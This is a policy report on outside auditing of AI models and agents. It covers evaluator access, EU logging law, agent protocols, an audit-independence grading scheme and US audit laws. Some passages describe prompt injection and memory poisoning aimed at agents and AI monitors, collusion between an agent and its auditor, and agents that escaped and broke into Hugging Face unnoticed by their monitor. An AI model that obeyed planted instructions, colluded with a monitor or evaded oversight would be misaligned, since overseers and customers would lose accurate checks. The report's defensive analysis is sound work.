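The evidence that evaluators themselves cause security problems is thin. Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some of their threats are hypothetical, and most of their real examples involve criminals, employees or contractors. In the most relevant example, Meta sent the full weights of its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers in 2023, and the weights ended up on a public file-sharing network. A leak of that kind is much harder if the weights stay on the developer's servers and evaluators study them through a controlled interface.

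Some of the safeguards could also weaken the audit. RUSI's list includes recording evaluators' sessions and reviewing their patterns of questions, which might reveal an attempt to steal the model. But a developer that can read an evaluator's questions can prepare its next model for them. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore calls for test environments in which the developer can't observe or influence the tests. A third party could keep the session records and show them to the developer only if there were signs of theft, though both sides would have to trust that party.

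### What EU law allows

The EU's AI Act gives the strongest rights of access to the European Commission. Under *Article 92*, the Commission's AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model to check its developer's compliance with the Act or to investigate large-scale "systemic" risks. It may evaluate a model for compliance only after finding that the information it requested is insufficient. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that developers can be fined for ignoring such requests, giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model. These enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, the date given in *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks.

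Article 92 mentions interfaces and source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted that July, lets the Commission request much more, including the weights, the infrastructure that runs the model, and permission to inspect and change the system's state during a test. The Commission may ask for everything the developer's own employees can use. It can also set a deadline and a minimum speed, which should prevent a developer from complying with an interface too slow to be useful. The Commission may make the developer stop logging the Commission's access where the integrity or secrecy of a test requires it.

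On paper, this covers every kind of model access in the biology example, but the power belongs to the Commission, and an outside evaluator benefits only if the Commission appoints it. The Commission can choose from a standing list of experts, appoint members of its scientific panel directly, or use a public procurement procedure.

When judging an expert's independence, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months and whether it has appointed the expert before. Neither automatically disqualifies an expert, but the most experienced evaluators are likely to have worked with developers. If an evaluator relied on Commission work instead, each appointment might count against it when it sought the next one.

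A broad power is also of little use without people who can run the tests. When the European Commission published the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025, the experts who had led the drafting of its *Safety & Security Chapter* urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff, in a statement that accompanies an online copy of the chapter.

The Code requires that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test signatories' models, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*. This applies only to models with systemic risk, and the drafters assumed that just 5 to 15 companies would have such models, so the rule creates a fairly small market. Signing the Code is voluntary, and a developer may show in other ways that it complies with the Act.

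The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the requirement for outside evaluation. Evaluators should get adequate access, which may include the model's activations, its reasoning text and the version with the fewest safeguards. A developer doesn't need outside evaluators if it has already shown that its model is as safe as a comparable one, or if it can't find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. The second exemption is understandable, but it means developers may not have to hire any evaluators when there are too few, which is when the requirement could do the most to help new ones get started.

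The Code also treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In three weeks or less, evaluators can usually run existing tests but have no time to design new ones or repeat those that failed. During a longer evaluation, however, the developer may change the model before release, and the results then describe a version that was never released.

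The Code is vaguer about how deep the access should go. It calls for "appropriate" access, which could mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues interpret these as black-box, grey-box and white-box access, with the company providing more information at each level. They suggest black-box access for a minor update, grey-box access for a large gain in ability, and white-box access when the decision to release a model depends on the result. This interpretation is sensible, but the Code doesn't require developers to follow it.

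EU law is more specific about what auditors of large social media platforms can access. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) notes that audits under the Digital Services Act come with comprehensive access to source code and all relevant data.

### What a standard could settle

Researchers don't agree on what "black-box access" includes. Charnock and colleagues count the full reasoning text as black-box access. Hurel and colleagues use the same three levels but move that text to grey-box. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes level 1 as black-box but includes both the reasoning text and the scores behind each possible next word. The other two papers class those scores as grey-box. A law that gave evaluators "black-box access" could therefore leave them without the text that exposed the problem in the biology example. It would be safer for the law to list the items evaluators must receive.

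A standard request form could name the model version, the items the evaluator needs, the purpose of each test and the security measures. The developer would have to reply within a fixed time and give reasons for any refusal. This would have helped the researchers who waited months for X. AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations, already sets minimum operating conditions, but it requires only "sufficient" technical access, which leaves the evaluator and developer to negotiate what that means.

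Secure test environments are another good candidate. OpenMined, which develops privacy software, has tried one with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute. The environment used secure areas of Nvidia chips to protect the model from the evaluator and the tests from the developer. So far the trials have involved only small systems that weren't in commercial use. If every developer offered the same kind of environment, an evaluator could reuse most of its black-box tests. This would help less with tools that read activations, because each model's internals are different and a lie detector built for one model usually needs retraining for another.

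Reports could follow a common format. Readers need to know which version the evaluator tested, with what access, for how long and with which safeguards on, as well as what would make the result out of date, such as a new tool or a weaker filter. Without these details, a buyer might compare a one-week public test of one model with a three-month study of another and choose the model that had received less scrutiny.

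Publication terms matter most for independence. After OpenAI's agents escaped, the company could remove anything that wasn't public from the evaluator's report. A standard could instead give the developer a deadline to correct factual errors and request the removal of trade secrets or dangerous details, while the evaluator keeps control of the conclusions. Regulators and the company's board could receive the full version. The published report should state where the evaluator removed material.

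Other decisions vary too much from case to case for a standard to settle. A new model may need tests that nobody has written yet. Experts have to judge whether a low score means the model lacks the ability or the test is poor, and how much biological detail is safe to publish. They also have to weigh the value of deeper access against the risk of a leak, which depends on both the model and the evaluator's security.

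The developer shouldn't make that last decision alone, because outsiders can't always tell a real security concern from an excuse. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes independent mediation for disputes over access. If a developer still refuses without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against the developer, as financial auditors do. In the biology example, an evaluator who could use only the public product should report that the product gave no correct answers and that the claim about the model itself remains unverified.

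## Logs and agent protocols: what a common record would let outside monitors see

An evaluator may test a model for a few weeks, but a company may then use it as an AI agent for months on jobs that no test covered. A monitor depends on the agent's log. Agents also deal with other companies' agents, so when something goes wrong, the explanation may be split between the logs of two companies with opposing interests.

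### One order in two logs

A useful log records the instruction the agent received, the text its model produced, each tool call (a request to other software, such as an order system) and its result, who acted, and when.

Suppose a hotel manager tells the hotel's agent to buy 40 chairs for no more than $4,000. The agent contacts a furniture supplier's sales agent, which picks the wrong product code and enters an order for 40 boxes of ten chairs. The supplier charges the hotel $32,000 instead of $3,200.

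The hotel hires a monitoring company to find out why. The hotel's log shows that its agent asked for 40 chairs and received confirmation for 40. The supplier's log shows an order for 40 of item C-10. Neither log looks wrong by itself. The supplier's agent was handling 60 conversations that hour, in a different time zone, and its log doesn't connect orders to conversations. The supplier can therefore claim that the hotel's agent asked for boxes, and the monitoring company can't prove otherwise.

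Now suppose both companies use a shared trace. Every record of the job carries the same trace number, and each step identifies the step that caused it. The monitoring company can put the records in order:

| Time (UTC) | Who acted | Type of record | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00:00 | Hotel manager | Instruction | Buy 40 chairs for no more than $4,000 |
| 09:00:04 | Hotel's agent | Model output | Plan to ask the supplier for 40 chairs |
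| 09:00:05 | Hotel's agent | Message | Request for 40 chairs, model C |
| 09:00:07 | Supplier's agent | Tool call | Order 40 of item C-10 |
| 09:00:08 | Supplier's order system | Result | 400 chairs, $32,000 |
| 09:00:09 | Supplier's agent | Message | Confirmation of an order for 40 |

The tool call shows that the supplier's agent made the mistake. A monitor could also have raised an alarm before the supplier shipped anything, but it would have needed live access to both logs to compare the $32,000 charge in the supplier's with the $4,000 limit in the hotel's.

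But a shared format doesn't require the supplier to show anyone its half of the trace, and it doesn't guarantee that this half is complete.

### What EU law requires of logs

The EU's AI Act requires logs only for high-risk systems, such as many recruitment tools. An agent that buys chairs probably isn't one. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act as lawmakers amended it in July 2026, with three main logging duties:

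- Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help people identify risks, follow how the system performs after its release and monitor its use.
- Article 19 requires the provider, usually the developer, to keep any of these logs under its control for at least six months.
- Article 26 gives the same duty to the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system.

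A job applicant whom a system rejects in January might complain in September and find that the log no longer exists.

The Act lists minimum log contents for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from a distance. Those logs must record when each use started and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who checked the result. For other systems, the provider has to work out which events are relevant. None of the three articles sets a file format.

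The EU AI Act's logging rules don't give independent outsiders access to logs. Under Article 21, a public authority can obtain a provider's logs if it gives reasons for its request. Deployers are in a better position than researchers, because the provider's instructions must explain, where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret the logs. A deployer could pass its logs to a monitoring company if privacy law and its contracts allow it.

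Many high-risk systems will run on another company's model, and that company may hold some of the most useful records. Article 25 requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the system's provider needs to comply with the Act. The EU's AI Office may publish voluntary template terms for these agreements. If those terms included logs in a common format, they could help monitors without a new law, though companies could ignore them.

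These duties were to apply from August 2026, but the July amendments postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, in areas such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

Engineers are using the time to write standards. The main one for logs is the international standard ISO/IEC 24970. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that it had reached its final draft by June 2026. A European standard that refers to it was still out for comment. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, a shop page with part of the 2025 draft, lists June 2027 as the publication date for the European version of the ISO text. That would give companies less than six months before the first logging duties apply.

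Under the 2025 draft, a log entry can include the time, the source, the type of event, the data and the event's severity. But entries can take any form from structured data to screenshots, and the draft offers a common data structure only as an example in an annex. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, confirms that the draft "does not impose a fixed schema" and adds that third parties may see logs only if they have permission and can keep them secure.

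The draft would still help outsiders by requiring a system's technical documentation to specify, where applicable, the structure of its logs. A monitoring company that obtained both the log and the documentation could write an importer without guessing what each field meant. It would need a new importer for every developer that chose a different structure, so the draft makes inspection possible but does little to reduce the work involved.

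The standard reasonably allows this flexibility because developers can't fully know what is worth recording until a system is in use. A medical scanner and a recruitment tool also need to record quite different things. However, the trace number, time and identity in the chair example would be useful for almost any agent, so a standard could require those and leave the rest open.

### Three voluntary standards for agents

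AI companies have moved faster than standards bodies, mainly because they want their products to work together. An agent protocol is a shared set of message rules that AI agents use to call tools or talk to other agents. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) mostly connects agents to tools, while Agent2Agent, which Google introduced in 2025, connects agents to each other. OpenTelemetry is a general system for recording what software does, and its AI conventions provide common names for details such as the model used and each step an agent takes.

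All three are now part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects and gets much of its money from technology companies. Google handed over Agent2Agent in 2025, and Anthropic gave MCP to the foundation's new Agentic AI Foundation that December. OpenTelemetry belongs to another part of the foundation, the Cloud Native Computing Foundation. No AI developer owns these standards outright, but companies that build or sell agents do much of the technical work on them.

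| Standard | What a monitor could read | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| MCP | The tool's name, the data the agent sent it, the result and any error | The user's original instruction, the model's reasoning, and actions that don't go through MCP |
| Agent2Agent | The task's number and status, and the messages and files that the agents exchanged | Each agent's memory, reasoning and tool calls |
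| OpenTelemetry's AI conventions | The model, the agent's steps, the tools it called, and how long everything took | The text of prompts and answers, unless someone turns on recording |

In the chair example, Agent2Agent messages would show a request for 40 chairs and a confirmation of 40, but not the mistake made between the two messages. If the supplier's agent reached its order system through MCP, the MCP messages would show the wrong product code but not the hotel's spending limit. OpenTelemetry could connect the two sides with a trace number, but by default the trace might show only that the supplier's agent had called an ordering tool at 09:00:07.

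MCP and Agent2Agent also specify how to send messages but don't require anyone to save them. A monitor must either copy the messages in transit or rely on a company that has saved them. A coding agent may run commands through a built-in tool that doesn't use MCP at all, which is one reason Apollo Research's Watcher needs special hooks.

OpenTelemetry comes closest to a common log, but it is unfinished. Its *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* makes recording prompts and responses optional. Greptime (2026), a database company, reports that one version of the conventions replaced the field for the AI system with one for the provider's name. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* says existing recording software should not change the version of the conventions it uses by default. Two companies could therefore follow the conventions but use different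 field names, and a monitor that looked for only one name would miss the other company's records.

In June 2026 OpenTelemetry moved its AI conventions to a separate repository so that they could develop at their own pace. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the new repository had no official release by 21 August. Wang still recommends using the conventions and keeping track of versions, because common names reduce the work of translating between systems. That is sensible advice for a company choosing software, but a law that copied the 2025 field names would already be out of date, as critics of mandates would expect.

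*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that many serious failures come from confusion over who was responsible for a task or whether anyone was supervising it. Even a complete log of inputs, outputs and tool calls can miss this. The hotel's log, for example, might not show whether the manager had to approve large purchases, or had approved this one without reviewing it.

### Grading an audit's independence

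A monitor that can read a log still has to decide whether to trust it. If a supplier's staff changed "400 chairs" to "40 chairs" after a hotel complained, the shared log would still be easy to read, but it would be false.

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes grading every audit of an AI agent from 0 to 3 on three scales. One measures the auditor's independence from the company, and another measures how much technology the auditor's tools share with the agent. The third grades the evidence by who could have altered the records undetected.

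| Grade | Who controls the auditor | Technology shared with the agent | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review themselves | Same model, safeguards, tools and hosting | The agent's own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same company | Different model version, but some shared parts | Logs controlled by the provider |
| 2 | An outside firm that the company pays | Different model family, vendor and tools | Signed records that reveal later changes |
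| 3 | Someone appointed and paid by a third party, with enforceable access | No shared AI components, and a separate route to the data | Records from secure hardware that proves which software produced them |

The audit's overall grade is its lowest score. A regulator could appoint an auditor with strong legal powers, but if the auditor used the same model as the agent and relied on the agent's own account, the audit would get a 0.

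To reach grade 2 on evidence, the supplier's system could compute a digest of each record as it was made, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the record. The system would sign the digests and commit them to a log that an outside witness checks. If someone later changed the number of chairs, the record would no longer match its digest. The supplier could still create a false record, so grade 3 requires secure hardware, which proves which software ran but not that it behaved well.

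The scale for shared technology is the most original part. Many monitors use AI to check AI, and two copies of the same model are likely to miss the same things. Suppose the agent and the AI auditor each miss a fault with probability p, and their misses have a correlation of ρ. The chance that both miss it is:

p² + ρp(1 − p)

If an auditor and an existing check each miss 10% of faults and their misses are unrelated, 1% of faults will get past both. If their misses are perfectly correlated, 10% will get past both, and the auditor adds nothing. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were equivalent to only about two independent judges. That implies a correlation of about 0.44, which would leave 4.9% of faults undetected. Using another vendor's model therefore helps, but less than it would if the misses were unrelated. Those judges were rating AI-generated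 text, so the figure may be different for audits.

A vendor can score well on one scale and badly on another. Apollo Research, which makes Watcher, is independent of Anthropic, but if Watcher used an Anthropic model to judge Claude Code, it would probably score no higher than 1 for shared technology. Records from hooks that Anthropic controls would probably score 1 for evidence.

Ghanem and Al-Bander then apply their grades to an imaginary agent that checks a company's invoices. They consider four problems: hidden instructions in a supplier's note that make the agent ignore a fault, a duplicate invoice with altered payee details, an employee who rewrites the log, and secret coordination between the agent and an auditing agent. For two of these problems, the following table gives the modelled chance that an audit would find and report the problem after the agent had missed it. The three scores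 follow the order of the table of grades.

| Audit | Scores | Hidden instructions | Rewritten log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent reviews itself | 0, 0, 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Internal team, same model family, provider's logs | 1, 0, 1 | 5.9% | 0% |
| Outside firm, same model family, tamper-evident logs | 2, 0, 2 | 8.9% | 90% |
| Internal team, separate technology, hardware-backed logs | 1, 3, 3 | 51.6% | 60% |
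| Outside firm, separate technology, hardware-backed logs | 2, 3, 3 | 77.3% | 90% |
| Regulator's auditor, separate technology, provider's logs | 3, 3, 1 | 85.9% | 0% |
| Regulator's auditor, separate technology, hardware-backed logs | 3, 3, 3 | 85.9% | 100% |

These percentages follow from values that Ghanem and Al-Bander chose, not from measurements of real audits. For the 5.9% figure, they assumed that 90% of the misses by a second agent from the same model family would have the same cause as the first agent's. The second agent would then catch only 9.9% of the faults that the first missed. They also assumed that an internal team would report 60% of what it caught, and 60% of 9.9% is 5.9%. With other plausible values, the result ranged from 2.0% to 15.7%.

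The zeros for rewritten logs are more reliable, because nobody can detect a change that leaves no trace. An auditor could check the log against another source, such as the hotel's copy of the order, but the model doesn't include one.

A more doubtful result is that an internal team with separate technology finds far more hidden instructions than an outside firm using the agent's own model family. This assumes the internal team reports 60% of what it finds. If it reported less than about 10%, the outside firm would do better. A company deliberately hiding something might well report that little, so this result isn't a good reason to prefer internal auditors.

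The overall grade can also mislead. Among audits with a grade of 1, the chance of finding the problem they handle worst ranges from 0% to 51.6%. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want auditors to publish all three scores, and they describe their suggested minimum scores for high-risk systems as provisional. They also plan to test the grading system by planting faults in real agents, which would be much better evidence.

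None of the grades shows whether a record is complete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a verification company that recorded the contents of 3,413 public web addresses. It had to exclude 82 because it might have read only part of the page, and in 74 of those cases its tool had stopped exactly at its limit of about 8 megabytes. The records were genuine, but anyone who assumed they covered the whole page would have been wrong. Auditors should therefore state whether each observation finished, what they sampled and what they left out.

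This would also have helped with Volkswagen's diesels, whose fault codes were genuine but didn't cover the cheating. Ghanem and Al-Bander note that Article 12 of the AI Act doesn't require logs to reveal tampering, so a company could comply with the Act and still score only 1 for evidence.

### The order to open Android

The EU has been much more specific when competition between AI companies is at stake. On 16 July 2026 it ordered Google to let rival AI assistants use 11 Android features on equal terms with Google's own services, such as Gemini. The order applies the equal-treatment rule in the Digital Markets Act.

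The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* lists the features Google must open to rivals. One lets an assistant operate other apps in a hidden window, for example to order food while the user does something else. Others let it read app data stored on the phone, respond to a spoken wake word, or get information from the microphone, camera and screen. Google must provide them free of charge, with complete documentation and a chance to test them. When Google adds a function to one of these features for its own services, rivals must get it at the same time.

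| Deadline | What Google must do |
|---|---|
| 1 February 2027 | Publish draft conditions for access to the five most sensitive features |
| 1 May 2027 | Publish the final conditions and start accepting applications |
| 1 August 2027 | Open the features, with one exception |
| 1 August 2028 | Let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once |

Google warned that the order could undermine users' privacy, safety and security by exposing sensitive data or system functions to other companies, according to TechCentral.ie's *EU forces Google to open up Android and its search engine*. The objection has merit, because an assistant that can read someone's email and operate their shopping apps could do a lot of damage if an attacker took control of it. But Gemini already has these powers, so the order adds to a risk that Google has accepted for its own product.

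The Commission responded by letting Google restrict the five most sensitive features, including app control, to assistants that meet privacy and security standards. Google and independent third parties will certify these assistants, and each application must get a decision within four weeks.

Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) is sceptical of this arrangement. Google approves the outside certifiers, can revoke certificates and chooses the body that hears appeals. Some conditions are also vague, such as the requirement to be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks". In an earlier decision about Apple, the Commission said that a gatekeeper couldn't have discretion over which companies benefit from the rule.

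Outsiders will also find it harder to check whether Google complies. The Commission's April draft required public versions of five kinds of progress report. The final order requires a public version only of the final report on each feature, and the others become public only if the Commission asks for them. The order also names fewer specific interfaces than the draft did. An outsider can call a named interface and compare the response with the documentation, but a general duty to provide a function is harder to test.

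The order gives AI auditors very little directly. The European Commission's press release, *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026), describes the order's purpose as letting competitors' AI services compete with Google's. The only outside evaluation the press release mentions concerns the anonymisation of Google's search data, which a separate order requires Google to share with other search engines. None of the 11 features gives anyone a record of what Gemini did on a person's phone.

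Auditors might still benefit in two ways. Services that don't use AI can apply for the features through a separate process, so a company could try to build an app that monitors assistants' on-screen actions with the user's consent, though it wouldn't have access to the instructions or reasoning behind them. The certification scheme may also create some work for security testers, who would test Google's competitors under rules that Google wrote.

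Unlike Article 12, the order names the features, sets dates and covers future improvements, so it is a more useful model for an auditing law. A similar order could require an AI developer to give approved monitors the same records that its own monitoring team uses.

### Privacy and security risks

OpenObserve, which sells monitoring software, points out that finding out why an AI model gave a bad answer usually means reading the prompt and the answer. These may contain medical details, passwords or business plans, which makes them dangerous to share. OpenTelemetry has good reason to leave prompts and answers out of logs by default, but a monitor without them may be unable to explain a failure.

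Keeping logs for longer makes a leak worse and can conflict with people's right to have their data deleted. The AI Act's six-month minimum does not apply where data protection law requires otherwise. Deletion can also be technically difficult. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2026) explains that the databases many agents use for memory often only mark an entry as deleted, and removing it completely takes a resource-intensive clean-up.

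Attackers can also use records to influence an agent. Wibowo and Polyzos describe memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants false information that the agent later retrieves and acts on. They also describe prompt injection, in which text the agent reads contains instructions that override its original ones. An AI monitor that reads logs has the same weakness. A dishonest supplier could add a sentence to an order telling any AI reader to treat the price as approved. If the monitor used the same model family as the hotel's agent, the trick might well work on both.

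A simple rule that compares the charge with the spending limit would be harder to fool. It doesn't follow written instructions, so it would flag the $32,000 order whatever the supplier had written beside it. Such rules can't judge everything, but they are a good first check for payments, file deletions and other actions with clear limits.

Companies can also share less. The hotel and the supplier could give a monitor the trace number, times, identities, product codes and amounts, and keep the full conversation private. For each hidden message, they would supply a digest computed from the message and a secret random number, so that nobody could work out a short message by trying likely ones. If they later disagreed about the order, the supplier would hand over the original message and the random number, and the monitor could use the digest to confirm that nobody had changed the message.

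This protects most conversations from unnecessary reading, and the monitor doesn't have to rely on the supplier's account of what the message contained. It still depends on the supplier having recorded the message. When two companies' agents interact, a monitor with access to both logs can compare them to check for missing messages. When an agent acts only within its developer's own systems, there may be no second log to compare.

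## Audit duties: do laws now give AI auditors paying customers?

A monitor that can read every log still needs somebody to pay for it. The invented monitoring vendor with only eight customers couldn't survive even with a common interface. During 2026, American governments began to create customers for AI auditors, or at least to prepare for them:

- **Illinois.** The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July, will make large AI developers hire an outside auditor every year.
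- **California.** Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September. SB 813 tells a state agency to set criteria for "independent verification organisations", and AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors.
- **The White House.** Six companies signed an accord on 29 September that calls for outside audits, and in December they agreed to hire an auditor by the end of the year.
- **Congress.** A discussion draft in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, would require audits twice a year by licensed auditors.

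| | Illinois | California | White House accord | Draft federal law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must hire an auditor | Large developers, yearly from 2028 | Nobody | Six companies, voluntarily | Large developers, every six months |
| Who may audit | Any competent firm with no financial interest in the developer | Registered auditors, from 2029 | Any independent auditor or evaluator | Organisations with a federal licence |
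| What the auditor may see | All materials "reasonably necessary" | No right of access | Left to each contract | Records, staff and systems |
| Required format or interface | Machine-readable summaries, in no particular format | None | None | None, though officials could set the form of reports |
| What the public sees | A summary and a redacted report | The auditor's details, but not its report | Nothing guaranteed | Combined findings from many audits |
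| Penalty for a developer that refuses | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | None | None | Up to $1 million a day |

### What an Illinois auditor will check

Illinois was the third state to regulate the safety practices of large AI developers, after California and New York, and the first to require an outside audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audit requirement applies to companies that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

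Each of these developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a weapon that kills more than 50 people. The auditor assesses the developer's internal controls and reports whether the developer has substantially complied, but doesn't have to judge whether the framework is any good.

An audit that checks developers against their own promises gives them a reason to promise less. Suppose one developer promises "appropriate testing" for biological risks, and another promises 20 days of testing with the safeguards removed. The first could pass after two days of tests, while the second could fail after 15 days despite testing far more thoroughly.

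The Act gives the auditor a broad right of access to "materials" but doesn't mention querying the model. An auditor could argue that it needs to do so, for example to confirm a test result. The developer may also require the auditor to work on the developer's premises without copying anything or taking notes. OpenAI set similar terms for the outside investigation of its escaped agents.

Those restrictions could be a serious problem for companies that make auditing tools. An auditor that can't copy a log can't load it into its own software, such as Transluce's Docent, unless the developer lets it install the software on site. The law could create very little work for toolmakers, even while creating plenty for people who read documents.

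The Act comes closest to an interoperability mandate in requiring large developers, when they release a model, to summarise their risk assessments in a "machine-readable format to facilitate verification of model claims." It doesn't name a format or list any fields, so two developers could comply with files that no single program could compare. The section titled "Interoperability" lets developers meet Illinois's requirements by following an equivalent federal rule and doesn't concern software.

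Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the Act, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). *Frontier AI Auditing* roughly estimates that a basic audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000, so hiring an auditor would usually be cheaper than paying the maximum fine. But a company with $500 million in revenue could easily afford either. The Act sets no separate fine for withholding materials from an auditor, though the Attorney General could argue that an audit without them doesn't satisfy the law.

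### California's rules for auditors

Under the final text of California's law on verification organisations, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no company has to hire one or undergo an audit in order to develop or operate AI. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) refers to "California's new audit requirements", but these apply to auditors. Latham & Watkins also found no audit duty in California's or New York's existing laws on advanced AI.

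SB 813 gives companies a mild reason to buy an audit. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, a court may treat an audit that followed a recognised standard as relevant but not conclusive evidence.

An earlier version of the bill would have created a state commission on AI safety, according to a California State Assembly analysis, and audits could have tested a system against an "advanced safety standard" as well as state law. The final version has no commission and defines an audit as a check on the controls a company needs to comply with state law.

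The registry law, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), uses the same definition. From January 2029, nobody may sell such an audit without registering. The law covers every kind of AI system, so it would apply to firms that check recruitment software as well as those that examine the most advanced models.

AB 1405 requires the auditor's report to describe any material gaps in the access it had. This is useful because a reader might otherwise mistake a shallow audit for a thorough one. But the auditor gives the report to the company it audited, which already knows what it withheld. The law doesn't require the company to show the report to anyone else.

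Registration could also be expensive. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reports an official estimate that an earlier version of the registry would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. The final law lets the state charge auditors fees up to the reasonable cost of running the registry. If 50 auditors registered and their fees covered the whole estimate, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year. The state may well charge less, but fees near that level would keep out many small firms.

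Licensed accountants get an easier route. They must register, but if they follow their own profession's rules, the law treats them as meeting its standards for reports and independence. A young company that specialises in testing AI has to meet California's new standards directly. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, had warned that AI auditing was still developing and that audits were costly, according to the California State Assembly analysis of AB 1405. Fees and paperwork will make audits more expensive, although a registry may give buyers more confidence in an unfamiliar auditor.

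Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports that Virginia has ordered a study of how to license AI auditors, which could lead to a bill in early 2027. The Coalition, a campaign group that advised on the Illinois and California bills, compares AI auditors to the big accounting firms. But the law requires thousands of those firms' clients to buy audits, while California is regulating AI auditors without yet guaranteeing them any clients.

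### A promise with a deadline

The White House accord could produce the first sales, because its signatories don't have to wait for 2028. They are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now includes Elon Musk's AI business, xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, both in training and in use.
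2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. A committee of independent board members receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor.

The auditor's task under the accord is broader than in Illinois. A developer could fully follow its published framework and still have a monitor that misses dangerous behaviour, as OpenAI's did when its agents broke into Hugging Face. But the accord creates no legal duty. President Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves.

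In December the companies agreed to deadlines, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December each must form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it must have minimum standards for those controls, and it should aim to hold a board committee meeting.

So each company must hire an auditor at least a month before the deadline for setting standards for the controls the auditor will assess. An experienced auditor could use that time to push for better standards, while a less assertive one could have little to do until the company chooses them. There is no deadline for finishing an audit, so a company could sign a contract in December and keep its promise without ever receiving a report.

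### The stricter federal draft

The House draft, dated 2 June 2026, uses the same size thresholds as the Illinois Act but gives the auditor a much harder task. The auditor must check compliance and also assess whether the developer's precautions are adequate, which the draft defines as keeping a model's expected benefits greater than its catastrophic risks.

That would stop a developer from passing an audit with only a vague framework. It would also require auditors to compare, say, faster medical research with a small chance of a pandemic. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) cautions that it is still "notoriously difficult" to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know, so two competent auditors could easily disagree.

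Auditors would need a licence from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. To get one, they would have to show they were independent of the AI industry and submit their tests and methods for approval. The Center would have to revoke the licence if the auditor's methods became obsolete, or if models it had verified turned out not to meet the standard. In return, the draft would protect auditors from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Without that protection, a small company might not dare to enter the business.

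The access clause is the best of the four. Developers would have to provide records, staff and systems promptly on request, and could restrict access only with narrow measures to protect secrets. The auditor would have to describe any material restriction in its report. The fine for withholding access would be the same as for failing to hire an auditor, and could reach $30 million after a month. But individual reports would go to the Center and be exempt from freedom of information requests.

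The audit requirement would end three years after the law passed, which is a problem for anyone thinking of investing in auditing tools. The first audit would be due after one year, with others at 18, 24 and 30 months, so each developer would have to buy only four or five. A company that spent the first year building a tool would have guaranteed customers for about two years after that.

For the same three years, the draft would also stop states from specifically regulating AI model development. That might suspend the Illinois audits, although states could still regulate what happens once a developer releases a model. Lawyers would probably argue about whether auditing a company's safety framework counts as regulating development or what happens after release. Until Congress decides, an auditor can't be sure whether to prepare for yearly compliance checks in Illinois or for much deeper federal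 ones.

### Six to ten customers

The rules cover largely the same companies, so adding together the customers each rule creates would count many of them more than once. The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* names Anthropic and OpenAI as companies subject to the Illinois Act, and Airia's *Illinois SB 315 Is a Governance Framework* (2026) adds Google. Meta and SpaceX probably qualify too. Nvidia has more than enough revenue, but it is less clear whether it has trained a model above the threshold. Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign the accord but may meet both tests. Some foreign developers may also meet them.

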